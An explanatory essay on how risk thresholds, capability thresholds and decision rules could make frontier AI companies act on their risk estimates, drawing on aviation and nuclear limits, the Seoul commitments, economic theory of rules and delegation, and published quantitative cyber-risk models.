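# Risk thresholds as a way to make AI companies act on their risk estimates

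## Release decisions, risk estimates and thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used such limits for decades. Since 2024 governments and researchers have pressed the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to adopt limits of their own. Part of the appeal is that a limit fixed before anyone knows the risk estimate should make a high estimate harder to ignore. Without such a limit, a company can study how far a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, arrive at an estimate that alarms its own staff, and still release the model on the planned date, because no rule requires it to act on the estimate.

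### Terms

A go or no-go decision settles whether a company may proceed with a risky step, such as a large training run, the use of a new model by its own staff, or the model's release to the public. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company making such a decision necessarily accepts some level of risk. It gives the example of a company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Once someone at the company writes that figure down, it becomes a risk estimate, which is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. An estimate can also use words instead of numbers, such as "unlikely but catastrophic", but it is then harder to hold anyone to it.

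A risk threshold sets a maximum for such estimates. Koessler and colleagues give a hypothetical threshold for cybercrime, under which an AI system may add no more than Y percentage points to the chance that criminals use it to cause X dollars of damage. They do not specify values for X and Y.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which the company must have extra safeguards before a step may proceed. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, restricted access, and protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reprints a typical capability threshold from OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025, the company's published policy on severe risks. A model counts as "High" in cybersecurity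 if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. This definition includes neither a probability nor an amount of damage. Ability is only a proxy for risk, because the harm a "High" model does will also depend on how many criminals get hold of it and how ready their targets are.

A compute threshold, which is set at a certain number of arithmetic operations in training, is cruder still. Under the EU AI Act, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) restates it, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it early, but it is a rough guide to ability, which is itself a rough guide to risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*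 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found wide agreement among 166 experts that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable. Compute works better as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A threshold affects what a company does only if it comes with a decision rule, a statement of what must happen when a model crosses it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from Meta: if a model reaches the "critical" level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Below that level, Meta committed only to considering risks and benefits together. The threshold therefore determines the decision at the critical level but only informs it at lower levels. A company that takes a step its decision rule forbids is overriding the rule.

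Companies do not use these terms consistently. Meta calls its limits "risk thresholds", but they depend on how far a model would enable an attack and include no estimate of likelihood. OpenAI used the same name in 2023 for levels of ability. Readers therefore have to check what each company proposes to measure.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Koessler and colleagues quote a limit from US aviation that shows what a finished risk threshold looks like. The probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. The limit comes from a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration circular, *AC 25.1309-1A*, which also puts the requirement in words, stating that catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable".

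In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. British guidelines of this kind go back to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE (1988) did so.

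Whoever sets a risk threshold must decide which harms count, over what period and in what area. US regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch (flying debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, which allows about the same total risk. These choices are harder for AI. Koessler and colleagues note that a period of twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, and the eventual attack would then fall outside the period. Where AI worsens an existing danger, they would usually apply the threshold to the absolute increase in risk, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Someone must still choose the baseline for measuring the increase, which might be a world without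 current AI systems or one that already contains competitors' models.

Regulators also disagree on how strict to be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable frequencies ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference. An AI company that wanted to borrow an existing limit would therefore have many to choose from. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few worked them out from costs and benefits.

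### Estimate, compare, reduce, repeat

Industries that use risk thresholds apply them as part of a routine, which ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, describes in general terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) goes through its stages for AI. The company first sets its criteria, including how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates likelihood and severity, and compares the result with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again, repeating this until the residual risk, the part that remains after safeguards, is acceptable. It releases the product only after that. If no safeguard reduces the risk enough, the company has to withhold the product, or recall it if it is already on the market.

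Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack with mass casualties. Its analysts estimate the chance at 5 in 10,000 for the model as trained, which is five times the limit, so the company can't release it. The company restricts the most dangerous functions to vetted users, which lowers the estimate to 2 in 10,000, still too high. Tighter filters and monitoring bring it down to 0.8 in 10,000, and the company may release the model. Without a limit, the analysts could have made the same three estimates, but the company would not have had to delay the release after the first.

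The final figure in the example is uncomfortably close to the limit, given how rough such estimates are. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to allow for weak tests, safeguards that fail and models that improve after the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers often leave this margin out.

### Two thresholds and the band between them

Many industries, including the UK nuclear industry, use two risk thresholds instead of one. If the risk is above the upper threshold, the activity may not proceed, however expensive it would be to make it safer. If the risk is below the lower threshold, the operator does not have to reduce it further. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The ALARP framework originated in the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

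If a plant's estimated risk to a member of the public is 1 in 50,000 per year, it falls between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The plant may run, but the operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The operator must therefore add even a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth. UKOPA (2025), in guidance for UK pipeline operators, notes that the Health and Safety Executive insists on gross disproportion in every case but does not define it. The executive suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances.

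The middle band maintains pressure to reduce risks that are already tolerable, but it also allows the kind of argument that the upper threshold rules out. Some critics have called ALARP vague, while others blame it for harmful risk aversion and for stifling innovation. An AI company with two such thresholds would face an outright prohibition only above the upper one and would weigh costs throughout the middle band.

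### Direct and indirect use

In the invented example, the company uses the risk threshold directly, by comparing the model's risk estimate with it when making the decision. Other industries mostly use their thresholds this way.

In indirect use, the company compares estimated risk with the limit earlier, when it chooses its capability thresholds. It works out the level of capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit, and which safeguards would keep the risk below it. This requires a risk model, which is an account of the steps that lead from capability to harm. The company then writes that capability level and those safeguards into its safety framework. When a new model is ready, staff test what it can do and compare the result with the capability threshold, without needing to estimate the model's risk. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety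 goals to judge whether plants need new requirements. For AI, Anterola and colleagues have tried the method on cyber risk, translating the companies' wording into expected annual harm. They present the calculation as a guide to where to set capability thresholds and say that it does not determine release decisions.

Direct use requires a new risk estimate for every model, and such estimates are still unreliable. Indirect use relies on the estimate made when the company set its capability threshold, which can become outdated. If the number of attackers has grown since then, a model just below that threshold may now carry more risk than the company meant to accept, and tests of the model's abilities won't reveal this. Koessler and colleagues propose combining the two, relying mainly on indirect use. Until estimates improve, they would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

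### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set risk thresholds for their models. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. The text, as archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They agreed to develop and deploy a model only if they assess that the residual risk stays below those thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy it at all. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies assess the risks themselves. As the summit closed, 27 nations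 also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

The signatories could define their thresholds by model capabilities, by estimates of risk, or by other factors such as safeguards and the context of deployment. Most chose capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explained this preference in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It said that risk thresholds have the most direct link to societal harm, but that AI has no long accident record like aviation's, and that a developer can measure what a model does far more easily than it can estimate what people will do with it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in 9 of the 12 company policies it compared in 2025. More than two years after the Seoul summit, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes the companies' thresholds as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based".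 So when a risk estimate affects a release decision at all, it mostly does so indirectly, through capability thresholds.

### The claim

One of several arguments Koessler and colleagues give for risk thresholds is that, unlike risk estimation alone, they "can help ensure risk estimation results are actually acted upon". This is relevant to a company that estimates an alarming level of risk but doesn't change its release date. Used directly, a threshold ties the estimate to a decision, which in the simplest version is go or no-go. When thresholds are used indirectly, the estimate is "enshrined" in capability thresholds, which are part of decision rules.

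Koessler and colleagues make this argument in one paragraph, without a case, an experiment or a comparison between companies that have thresholds and companies that only estimate risk. Their wording is suitably cautious ("can help", "may help"), but they assume a good deal about the process around the threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) states more explicitly that quantifying risk is not enough and that thresholds are meaningful only when they are tied to decisions such as halting development or restricting deployment. Even then, a company with an honest estimate, a threshold and a decision rule could override the rule when a release is at stake, and Koessler and colleagues do not explain in that paragraph why it would hold back.

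## Why a threshold might make a company act on its estimate

A company will hold back a profitable but dangerous model if breaking its own rule would cost it more than the release would earn. An example with invented round numbers gives a rough idea of how high that cost would have to be.

### A worked example

Suppose a company expects to earn $2bn by releasing a model. Its analysts estimate a 5% chance that the model will contribute to a catastrophe costing $100bn. The company would bear $10bn of that, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest.

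For the company, the expected cost of the catastrophe is 5% of $10bn, or $0.5bn, so it expects to gain $1.5bn from the release. For society, the expected cost is 5% of $100bn, or $5bn. If the company's $2bn is the only benefit, society's expected net loss is $3bn. So even if the analysts are right and the company's leaders believe them, the release will still look profitable.

A release with benefit B and a probability p of harm H is worthwhile for society only if B > p × H, or p < B/H. Here B/H is $2bn divided by $100bn, or 2%. The company counts only its own $10bn share of the harm, so its cutoff is $2bn divided by $10bn, or 20%. If p is between 2% and 20%, the company gains from a release that makes society worse off. A limit of 2% rules out every release in that range, including this one, if the company keeps to it.

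The limit also changes how much the company will spend on safeguards. Suppose that better filters and monitoring would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 2%. Without a limit, they would cut the company's expected loss by $0.3bn (3% of $10bn), so it would pay at most that much for them, although they are worth $3bn to society. With the limit, the company can't release the model without them, so it would pay up to $1.8bn, the value to the company of a release at 2% risk.

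A company acting on these figures alone would choose a limit of 20% rather than 2%. A stricter limit has to come from a government, from leaders who care about the harm to others, or from a company that expects something in return, such as its customers' trust. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators are "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, but they encourage companies to start experimenting without waiting for regulators.

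### Four premises

The argument that a threshold makes a company act on its risk estimate has four premises: the estimate is informative about the danger, the company sets the limit before it knows the estimate, an estimate above the limit triggers a stated consequence, and the company is worse off if it breaks the rule.

The example treats the 5% as a fact, but real estimates of AI risk are unreliable. If the analysts could just as easily have arrived at 1% for the same model, a 2% limit would stop some harmless releases and let some dangerous ones through. But the estimate doesn't have to be exact. If the true risk is 30% and the analysts put it at 10%, the limit still produces the right decision despite the large error. The limit's usefulness depends on how often the estimate falls on the correct side of it.

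Setting the limit early is meant to prevent motivated reasoning, or finding reasons for a conclusion one already wants. Before the tests, the leaders in the example might all agree that a 2% chance of catastrophe is the most they would accept. If the estimate turns out to be 5% and a launch date is approaching, they may sincerely come to feel that 5% is tolerable given the benefits. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to argue "in hindsight" that a risk is acceptable. A written limit makes this harder, because the leaders would first have to admit that they had changed their minds. This could help a well-meaning company even if nobody outside would punish it for exceeding the limit.

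Companies can also change a limit after setting it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions of AI companies' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes under a strict standard, which requires the account to make clear what changed and in which direction, and 30% under a lenient one. Under the strict standard, they missed 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who designed the study, reviewed about a third of the entries. The figures cover all kinds of commitments, not only thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that some companies may have weakened commitments because they had learned that the originals were badly calibrated.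 Outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason unless the company explains the change.

AI companies usually set out what they will do if a threshold is crossed in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "if-then commitment". For instance, if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use biological or chemical weapons, the developer will strengthen its security, control deployment and monitor use in real time. Such a commitment works only if someone can check whether the company has done enough. If the company in the example had promised only to "consider further safeguards" above 2%, it could keep that promise without adding any safeguards and still collect its $1.5bn.

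That $1.5bn is also the minimum penalty for a breach if the rule is to hold. Under a voluntary policy, the penalty is bad press, resignations and lost trust, and it is hard to know whether these add up to anything like $1.5bn. Halac and Yared's *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Self-Enforcement* studies a similar problem, in which a government is tempted to overspend and no outside power can force it to obey its own deficit limit. The limit holds only if the government would rather comply than be punished for a breach, and if whoever carries out the punishment also prefers to go through with it. The second condition looks hard for an AI company to meet. Investors would share in the profits of the forbidden release, and many customers would want to use the model. Staff who object can resign, but they would give up pay and influence.

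### The reward for a low estimate

A binding limit gives the company a reason to want a low estimate. Without the limit, it gained nothing by understating the risk, since it was going to release the model anyway. With a limit of 2%, an estimate of 1.9% instead of 5% is worth $1.5bn to the company. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that because risk estimation is uncertain and partly subjective, companies can produce the results they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". The limit may therefore shift the dispute from whether a 5% risk is acceptable to whether the risk is really 5%.

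If the company gives in to this temptation, the limit can leave society worse off than no limit would, because the release still goes ahead but now nobody outside the team knows that the analysts' honest estimate was 5%.

Banks have faced the same temptation, because under the international Basel rules the capital that a bank must hold against losses depends heavily on its own measures of risk. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs went through several events in a row that its models implied should happen once in 10¹³⁵ years (Colliard, 2015). That could have been an honest modelling error, but evidence from Germany is harder to explain that way. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on individual loans and found that banks systematically underreported risk after regulators tied capital requirements to the banks' models, and that the banks with most to gain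 underreported most. An earlier version of the study found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the default rates that followed.

A penalty can offset the reward for a false estimate if someone is likely enough to discover it. Suppose an audit catches a false estimate 30% of the time, but only after the company has released the model and made its money. The fine must then exceed $5bn, because the expected penalty is 30% of the fine and must exceed the $1.5bn gain. If the audit happens before the release and can stop it, a smaller fine is enough, because a company that is caught also loses the $1.5bn. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives the general condition for this second case. The paper is about audits of proposals made by AI agents, but the same arithmetic applies. If V is the gain from a false report, L the penalty and p the chance of detection, then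 p × (V + L) must be at least V, leaving aside the cost of preparing the report. With the numbers here, the fine must be at least $3.5bn.

Both figures rise steeply as detection becomes less likely. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $15bn if the audit came after the release. If nobody can detect a profitable misreport, no finite penalty deters it, as *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) shows for operators who misreport which AI model they are running. This is worrying for AI risk estimates, because an analyst can usually lower an estimate from 5% to 2% without lying. A more optimistic assumption about how many criminals have the skill to use the model may be enough. An auditor might disagree with the assumption but would struggle to prove it false.

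Koessler and colleagues offer several replies, one of which is to divide the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor would estimate how much the model helps with the idea, and others would estimate how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily aim for a total just below 2%. But the steps' probabilities are multiplied together, so small errors in the same direction compound. If all five assessors set their figures about 17% too low, an overall estimate of 5% falls to 2%. Someone must also choose the steps and combine the answers, and that person can see the total.

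They also suggest bringing in more assessors, with more varied backgrounds and from outside the company. Outsiders help only if they don't depend on the company for their next contract. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. According to 3ie, which funds impact evaluations, the trial covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent agencies repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors chosen and paid by the plants systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures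 were typically higher. The new system led auditors to report more truthfully and plants to reduce their pollution.

The Gujarat result is encouraging, especially because the plants changed their behaviour and not only their paperwork. But an independent agency can remeasure a chimney's emissions, while an AI auditor can repeat a test of what a model can do but can't measure whether the chance of a catastrophe was 5% or 2%. If the model is released and no catastrophe follows, both figures remain plausible.

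The remaining reply is that a regulator could verify the company's estimates, or even produce its own. A regulator does not have $1.5bn at stake and may know more than the company about who is planning attacks. But it knows less about the model and would need considerable expertise to review each estimate.

Koessler and colleagues think that using risk thresholds indirectly, to set capability thresholds, weakens the temptation to underestimate risk but doesn't remove it. No particular release depends on the estimate when analysts make it, but a company can foresee that a low estimate will give it a more generous capability threshold. When it later tests a new model, it will have a reason to hope the model does badly.

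### Rules against discretion

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that binding a policymaker with a rule can produce better results than letting them do what seems best at the time, even if they are well informed and want exactly what society wants. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. People would build elsewhere if they expected the government to leave them unprotected, but they know that once the houses are there, the government's best choice will be to protect them with dams and levees. So they build, and the government pays for the protection. Each government decision makes sense at the time, but the result is worse than if a law had banned the houses.

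The policymaker's trouble in this case comes from other people's expectations, not from bias or weakness. An AI company may have a similar problem. If product staff expect a release whatever the risk estimate is, they will promise the model to customers and announce a date. By the time the estimate arrives, cancelling will be so expensive that release may be the best choice left. If staff instead expected the company to keep to its threshold, they would leave the date open and ask for safeguards earlier. On this argument, a threshold has much of its effect months before anyone compares an estimate with it.

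In the worked example, the problem is instead that the company's interests differ from society's. The economics of delegation deals with such cases, where someone with authority (the principal) can leave a decision to an agent who is better informed but biased. Binding the agent to a strict rule removes the effects of the bias, but it also prevents the agent from using its information. A strict rule is better when the harm from the bias would exceed the benefit of that information.

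Imagine ten models like the one in the example, each with an official estimate of 5%. The company's engineers can tell from information the estimate leaves out that five of the models carry a risk of 1% and the other five a risk of 9%. Releasing a 1% model brings society $2bn in benefits and $1bn in expected harm, for a net gain of $1bn. Releasing a 9% model brings the same benefits but $9bn in expected harm, for a net loss of $7bn. An unbiased decision-maker with the engineers' knowledge would release only the five safer models, and society would gain $5bn. The company, whose own break-even point is 20%, would release all ten, and society would lose $30bn. A strict limit of 2% would block all ten, which is $30bn better for society than leaving the decision to the company but $5bn worse than leaving it to someone unbiased.

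Discretion could still be the better choice if the company only partly shared society's interests. If it bore $25bn of the $100bn, a 9% risk would cost it $2.25bn, more than the $2bn it would earn, so it would hold back the dangerous models and release the safe ones. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) gives a general form of this condition for yes-or-no decisions based on a public prediction. The principal should delegate if and only if she would make the same decision as the agent after seeing the agent's information.

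A rule can limit an agent's choices and still leave it some discretion. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies a principal who lets an agent choose freely within limits, and finds that a simple range of permitted decisions works best if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) reaches a similar conclusion about central banks, which know things about the economy that the public does not but are tempted to stimulate it with unexpected inflation. It finds that the best policy is to cap inflation and let the bank choose freely below the cap. The cap should be lower when the temptation is stronger, and the bank should have no discretion if the temptation is severe and its private information is unimportant.

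In the main example that Athey and colleagues use, temptation raises average inflation by a fixed amount, U, if nothing restrains the bank. The variance of the bank's private information, σ², measures how much that information changes from one period to the next. Their equations imply that a fixed rate of zero inflation is better than complete freedom when U² is greater than σ²/2. The rule therefore does better relative to freedom as temptation grows, and worse as the bank's private information varies more.

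A risk threshold resembles a central bank's inflation cap, since the company uses its own judgement below it and has no choice above it. AI companies seem to have plenty of temptation and private information, but nobody has measured either, so the theory can't settle how strict their limits should be. The comparison also has a weakness, because an AI company produces the risk estimate that it compares with the limit, whereas a central bank can't pretend to have stayed under its cap when everyone can see the inflation rate.

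### Inform or determine

Koessler and colleagues advise that risk thresholds should, for now, inform decisions but not determine them. The theory only partly supports this advice. Poor estimates make a strict rule block more safe models, but they don't reduce a company's bias. In the example with ten models, the official estimate was wrong for every model, and the strict rule still did far better than the company's judgement.

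The advice is also in some tension with their claim that thresholds help ensure that companies act on risk estimates. They expect other considerations to count alongside the threshold, including the company's own business risks and whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. They also accept that a company might keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggest is too lax, because the capability is very useful or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. These can all be sound reasons, but a company that had already decided to go ahead would give the same ones.

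If the company does the weighing, a threshold that only informs its decision does very little to make it act on its estimate. The leaders in the example would note that 5% is more than 2%, weigh this against $1.5bn, and release the model. But Koessler and colleagues also describe middle options, in which crossing the threshold automatically triggers something short of a ban.

The mildest requirement a threshold can trigger is that the company notify its board of directors. This ensures that the estimate reaches people who can stop the release, and it leaves a record that would embarrass them if things went wrong. But a board that looks after the company's interests faces the same trade-off as the managers and has the same reason to approve the release. Notification is most useful when managers would otherwise keep the estimate to themselves.

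Giving the decision to a regulator changes more, because a regulator acting for society would count the expected loss of $3bn. The threshold would still not determine whether the release goes ahead, since the regulator could allow it after looking at the benefits or the quality of the estimate. If the regulator is too busy or too poorly informed to respond, the release goes ahead when the regulator has only a veto, but not when the company needs its permission.

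Compulsory extra tests, perhaps by outside evaluators, address the unreliability of risk estimates that led Koessler and colleagues to their advice. For the ten models, tests good enough to separate those with a 1% risk from those with a 9% risk would let society gain the $5bn lost under the strict rule. This would work only if another rule determined what happens after the tests, because otherwise the company would learn which of its models were dangerous and release them anyway.

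A regulator could also let the company override the limit by paying a fine. Because the company bears a tenth of any harm, releasing a model with a 1% risk is worth $1.9bn to it, and releasing one with a 9% risk is worth $1.1bn. If each override carried a fine of $1.5bn, the company would pay to release the safer models but not the riskier ones, so its private information would affect which models were released without the regulator having to learn it. But the fine has to lie between $1.1bn and $1.9bn, and a regulator would rarely know those figures well enough to set it.

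A threshold can therefore lead to action without determining whether to release, as long as it determines something else, such as who makes that decision or which tests must come first. If it only informs each step, it adds little to the estimate.

### Six failure points

The link from a risk estimate to a go or no-go decision can break in six places. In the worked example, where the honest estimate is 5% and the limit 2%, they would look like this:

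1. The company has no estimate in time. It makes the decision while its analysts are still running tests, so there is nothing to compare with the limit.
2. The limit has no consequence attached. Everyone agrees that 5% is above 2%, but the company's policy doesn't state what must happen next.
3. Someone lowers the estimate. The analysts adopt a kinder assumption about how many attackers could use the model, and the figure becomes 1.9%.
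4. The company raises or redefines the limit. It might move the limit to 6%, or decide to count only the risk that its model adds to that of competitors' models.
5. The company overrides the rule. It accepts both the estimate and the limit, and releases the model all the same.
6. The company takes the risky step outside the rule's scope. If the rule covers only public release, the company can put the model to work internally or supply it to selected partners.

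A company that wants to go ahead with a release can lower its estimate, override the limit openly or rewrite the limit, and it will tend to choose whichever costs least. Suppose a regulator imposes a $6bn fine for false estimates and catches 30% of them after release. Lowering the estimate then costs the company $1.8bn on average, which is more than the release is worth. But if an open override costs only $0.5bn in bad publicity, the company can leave the estimate at 5%, break the rule in public and come out $1bn ahead. If the regulator then fines overrides as well, the company may find it cheaper to rewrite the limit before the next model is ready, particularly if few people outside the company will notice the change.

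## Turning a risk estimate into a capability threshold

Most AI companies decide whether to release a model by testing what it can do, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still describes such tests as the dominant method. Under this approach, a risk estimate can affect the decision only if someone has already used it to choose which test result counts as too dangerous.

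Koessler and colleagues outline how a company can use a risk model to turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold. To apply the capability threshold to real AI models, the company also has to pick a test score that signals the capability, lower that score a little for safety, and decide which safeguards a model that scores above it will need.

### From a limit to a test score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifty criminal groups each have a 0.2% chance per year of carrying out a cyberattack that causes over $1bn of damage. If the groups act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds in a given year is 0.998^50, or 90.5%. The chance of at least one such attack is therefore 9.5% per year. Suppose also that an AI company decides a new model may raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points, to 14.5%.

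Its analysts then model how AI would change the two quantities. They judge that Model A would help the existing groups slightly, raising each one's chance to 0.25%. Model B, which is more capable, would raise the chance to 0.3% and make attacks easy enough that thirty new groups would start trying.

| | Groups | Yearly chance per group | Chance of at least one attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
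| No new model | 50 | 0.20% | 9.5% | none |
| Model A | 50 | 0.25% | 11.8% | about 2 points |
| Model B, no safeguards | 80 | 0.30% | 21.4% | about 12 points |
| Model B, with safeguards | 55 | 0.22% | 11.4% | about 2 points |

Model A stays within the limit and Model B goes far beyond it, so the capability threshold lies somewhere between them. Most of the extra risk from Model B comes from the newcomers. If Model B helped only the original fifty groups, the chance of an attack would be 13.9%, just inside the limit. A test of how much the model helps experienced hackers would therefore miss most of this extra risk.

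The company now needs to translate its risk limit into a test score. Suppose it has a set of hacking tasks, of which Model A solves 30% and Model B solves 60%. If the number of groups and their chance of success both rise in a straight line between those scores, the modelled risk reaches the limit at a score of about 39%. The company sets its capability threshold at 35% to leave a safety margin.

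Model B is over the threshold, so the company can't release it as it is. The company vets customers and blocks requests for attack tools, and its analysts estimate that these safeguards would hold the number of groups to 55 and each group's chance to 0.22%. That would bring the yearly probability down to 11.4%, so the company may release the model.

This last step needs a new risk estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes companies as using two thresholds in sequence, one for whether a model has a dangerous capability and another for whether it is acceptable with safeguards. A test score can show whether the model has the capability, but whether it is acceptable with safeguards depends on how many criminals they will stop, which no test of hacking ability measures. A company could avoid the new estimate by listing the required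 safeguards in advance, but the list would have to suit every model above 35%, including models far more capable than Model B.

### Published risk models

The numbers in the example are made up, but since 2025 several research groups have tried to produce real ones. Campos and colleagues (2025) made risk modelling a key part of a risk-management framework for AI developers. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, note that the framework did not detail how to assess the risks, and report a pilot study of one method.

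The pilot covered a single step of an attack, in which a criminal group that has tricked an employee of a large company into letting it in must develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI. Cybersecurity experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest task and 5.5 hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

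The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. The experts had worked in two groups, whose estimates differed widely. On the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three remaining experts in one group gave 55% to 60%, while the two in the other group each gave 33%. If a company had set its limit at 50%, the first group's answers would have put the capability threshold just below this task. A model that solved the task would still have been well within the limit by the second group's answers.

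Both groups knew from the question what the AI model could do, but they disagreed about what that meant. The first group thought that many criminals have little technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that real malware work is much messier than a puzzle. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't help, and they recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

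SaferAI, the non-profit where most of the pilot's researchers worked, later extended the approach to whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that resembles the worked example but has more parts. Analysts estimate the number of attackers, how many attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. They make these estimates first without AI and then for several levels of AI capability. To estimate the chance of success, they break an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and multiply the steps' probabilities.

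For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the yearly damage for each draw. The resulting spread of possible damage allows claims such as "if a model scores above X on this benchmark, we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage exceeds $1bn". A company could compare such a claim with a risk threshold.

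*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It found that the best AI models of October 2025 raised the expected damage for seven of them and lowered it for top-level espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One explanation for the decreases is that AI tools of that generation would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the decrease seems to be an artefact, because the estimates with AI had narrower ranges than those without it and left out some of the very costly outcomes that had raised the average without AI.

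Those estimates came from a language model. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. A full set of answers for that scenario would have required 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten quantities at five levels of capability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

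The language model and the human experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Over the whole calculation, the experts' estimate of how much AI increases the damage could be more than ten times the language model's. An error of that size would reverse the decision in the worked example, because the company could release Model B without any safeguards if it added 1.2 points instead of 12.

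The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet, but they think the models can already help with comparisons, such as which kinds of attack to defend against first. In a small check of the method, they gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities for attacks without AI, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can spot badly wrong probabilities for attacks without AI, but estimating how AI will change those probabilities is harder.

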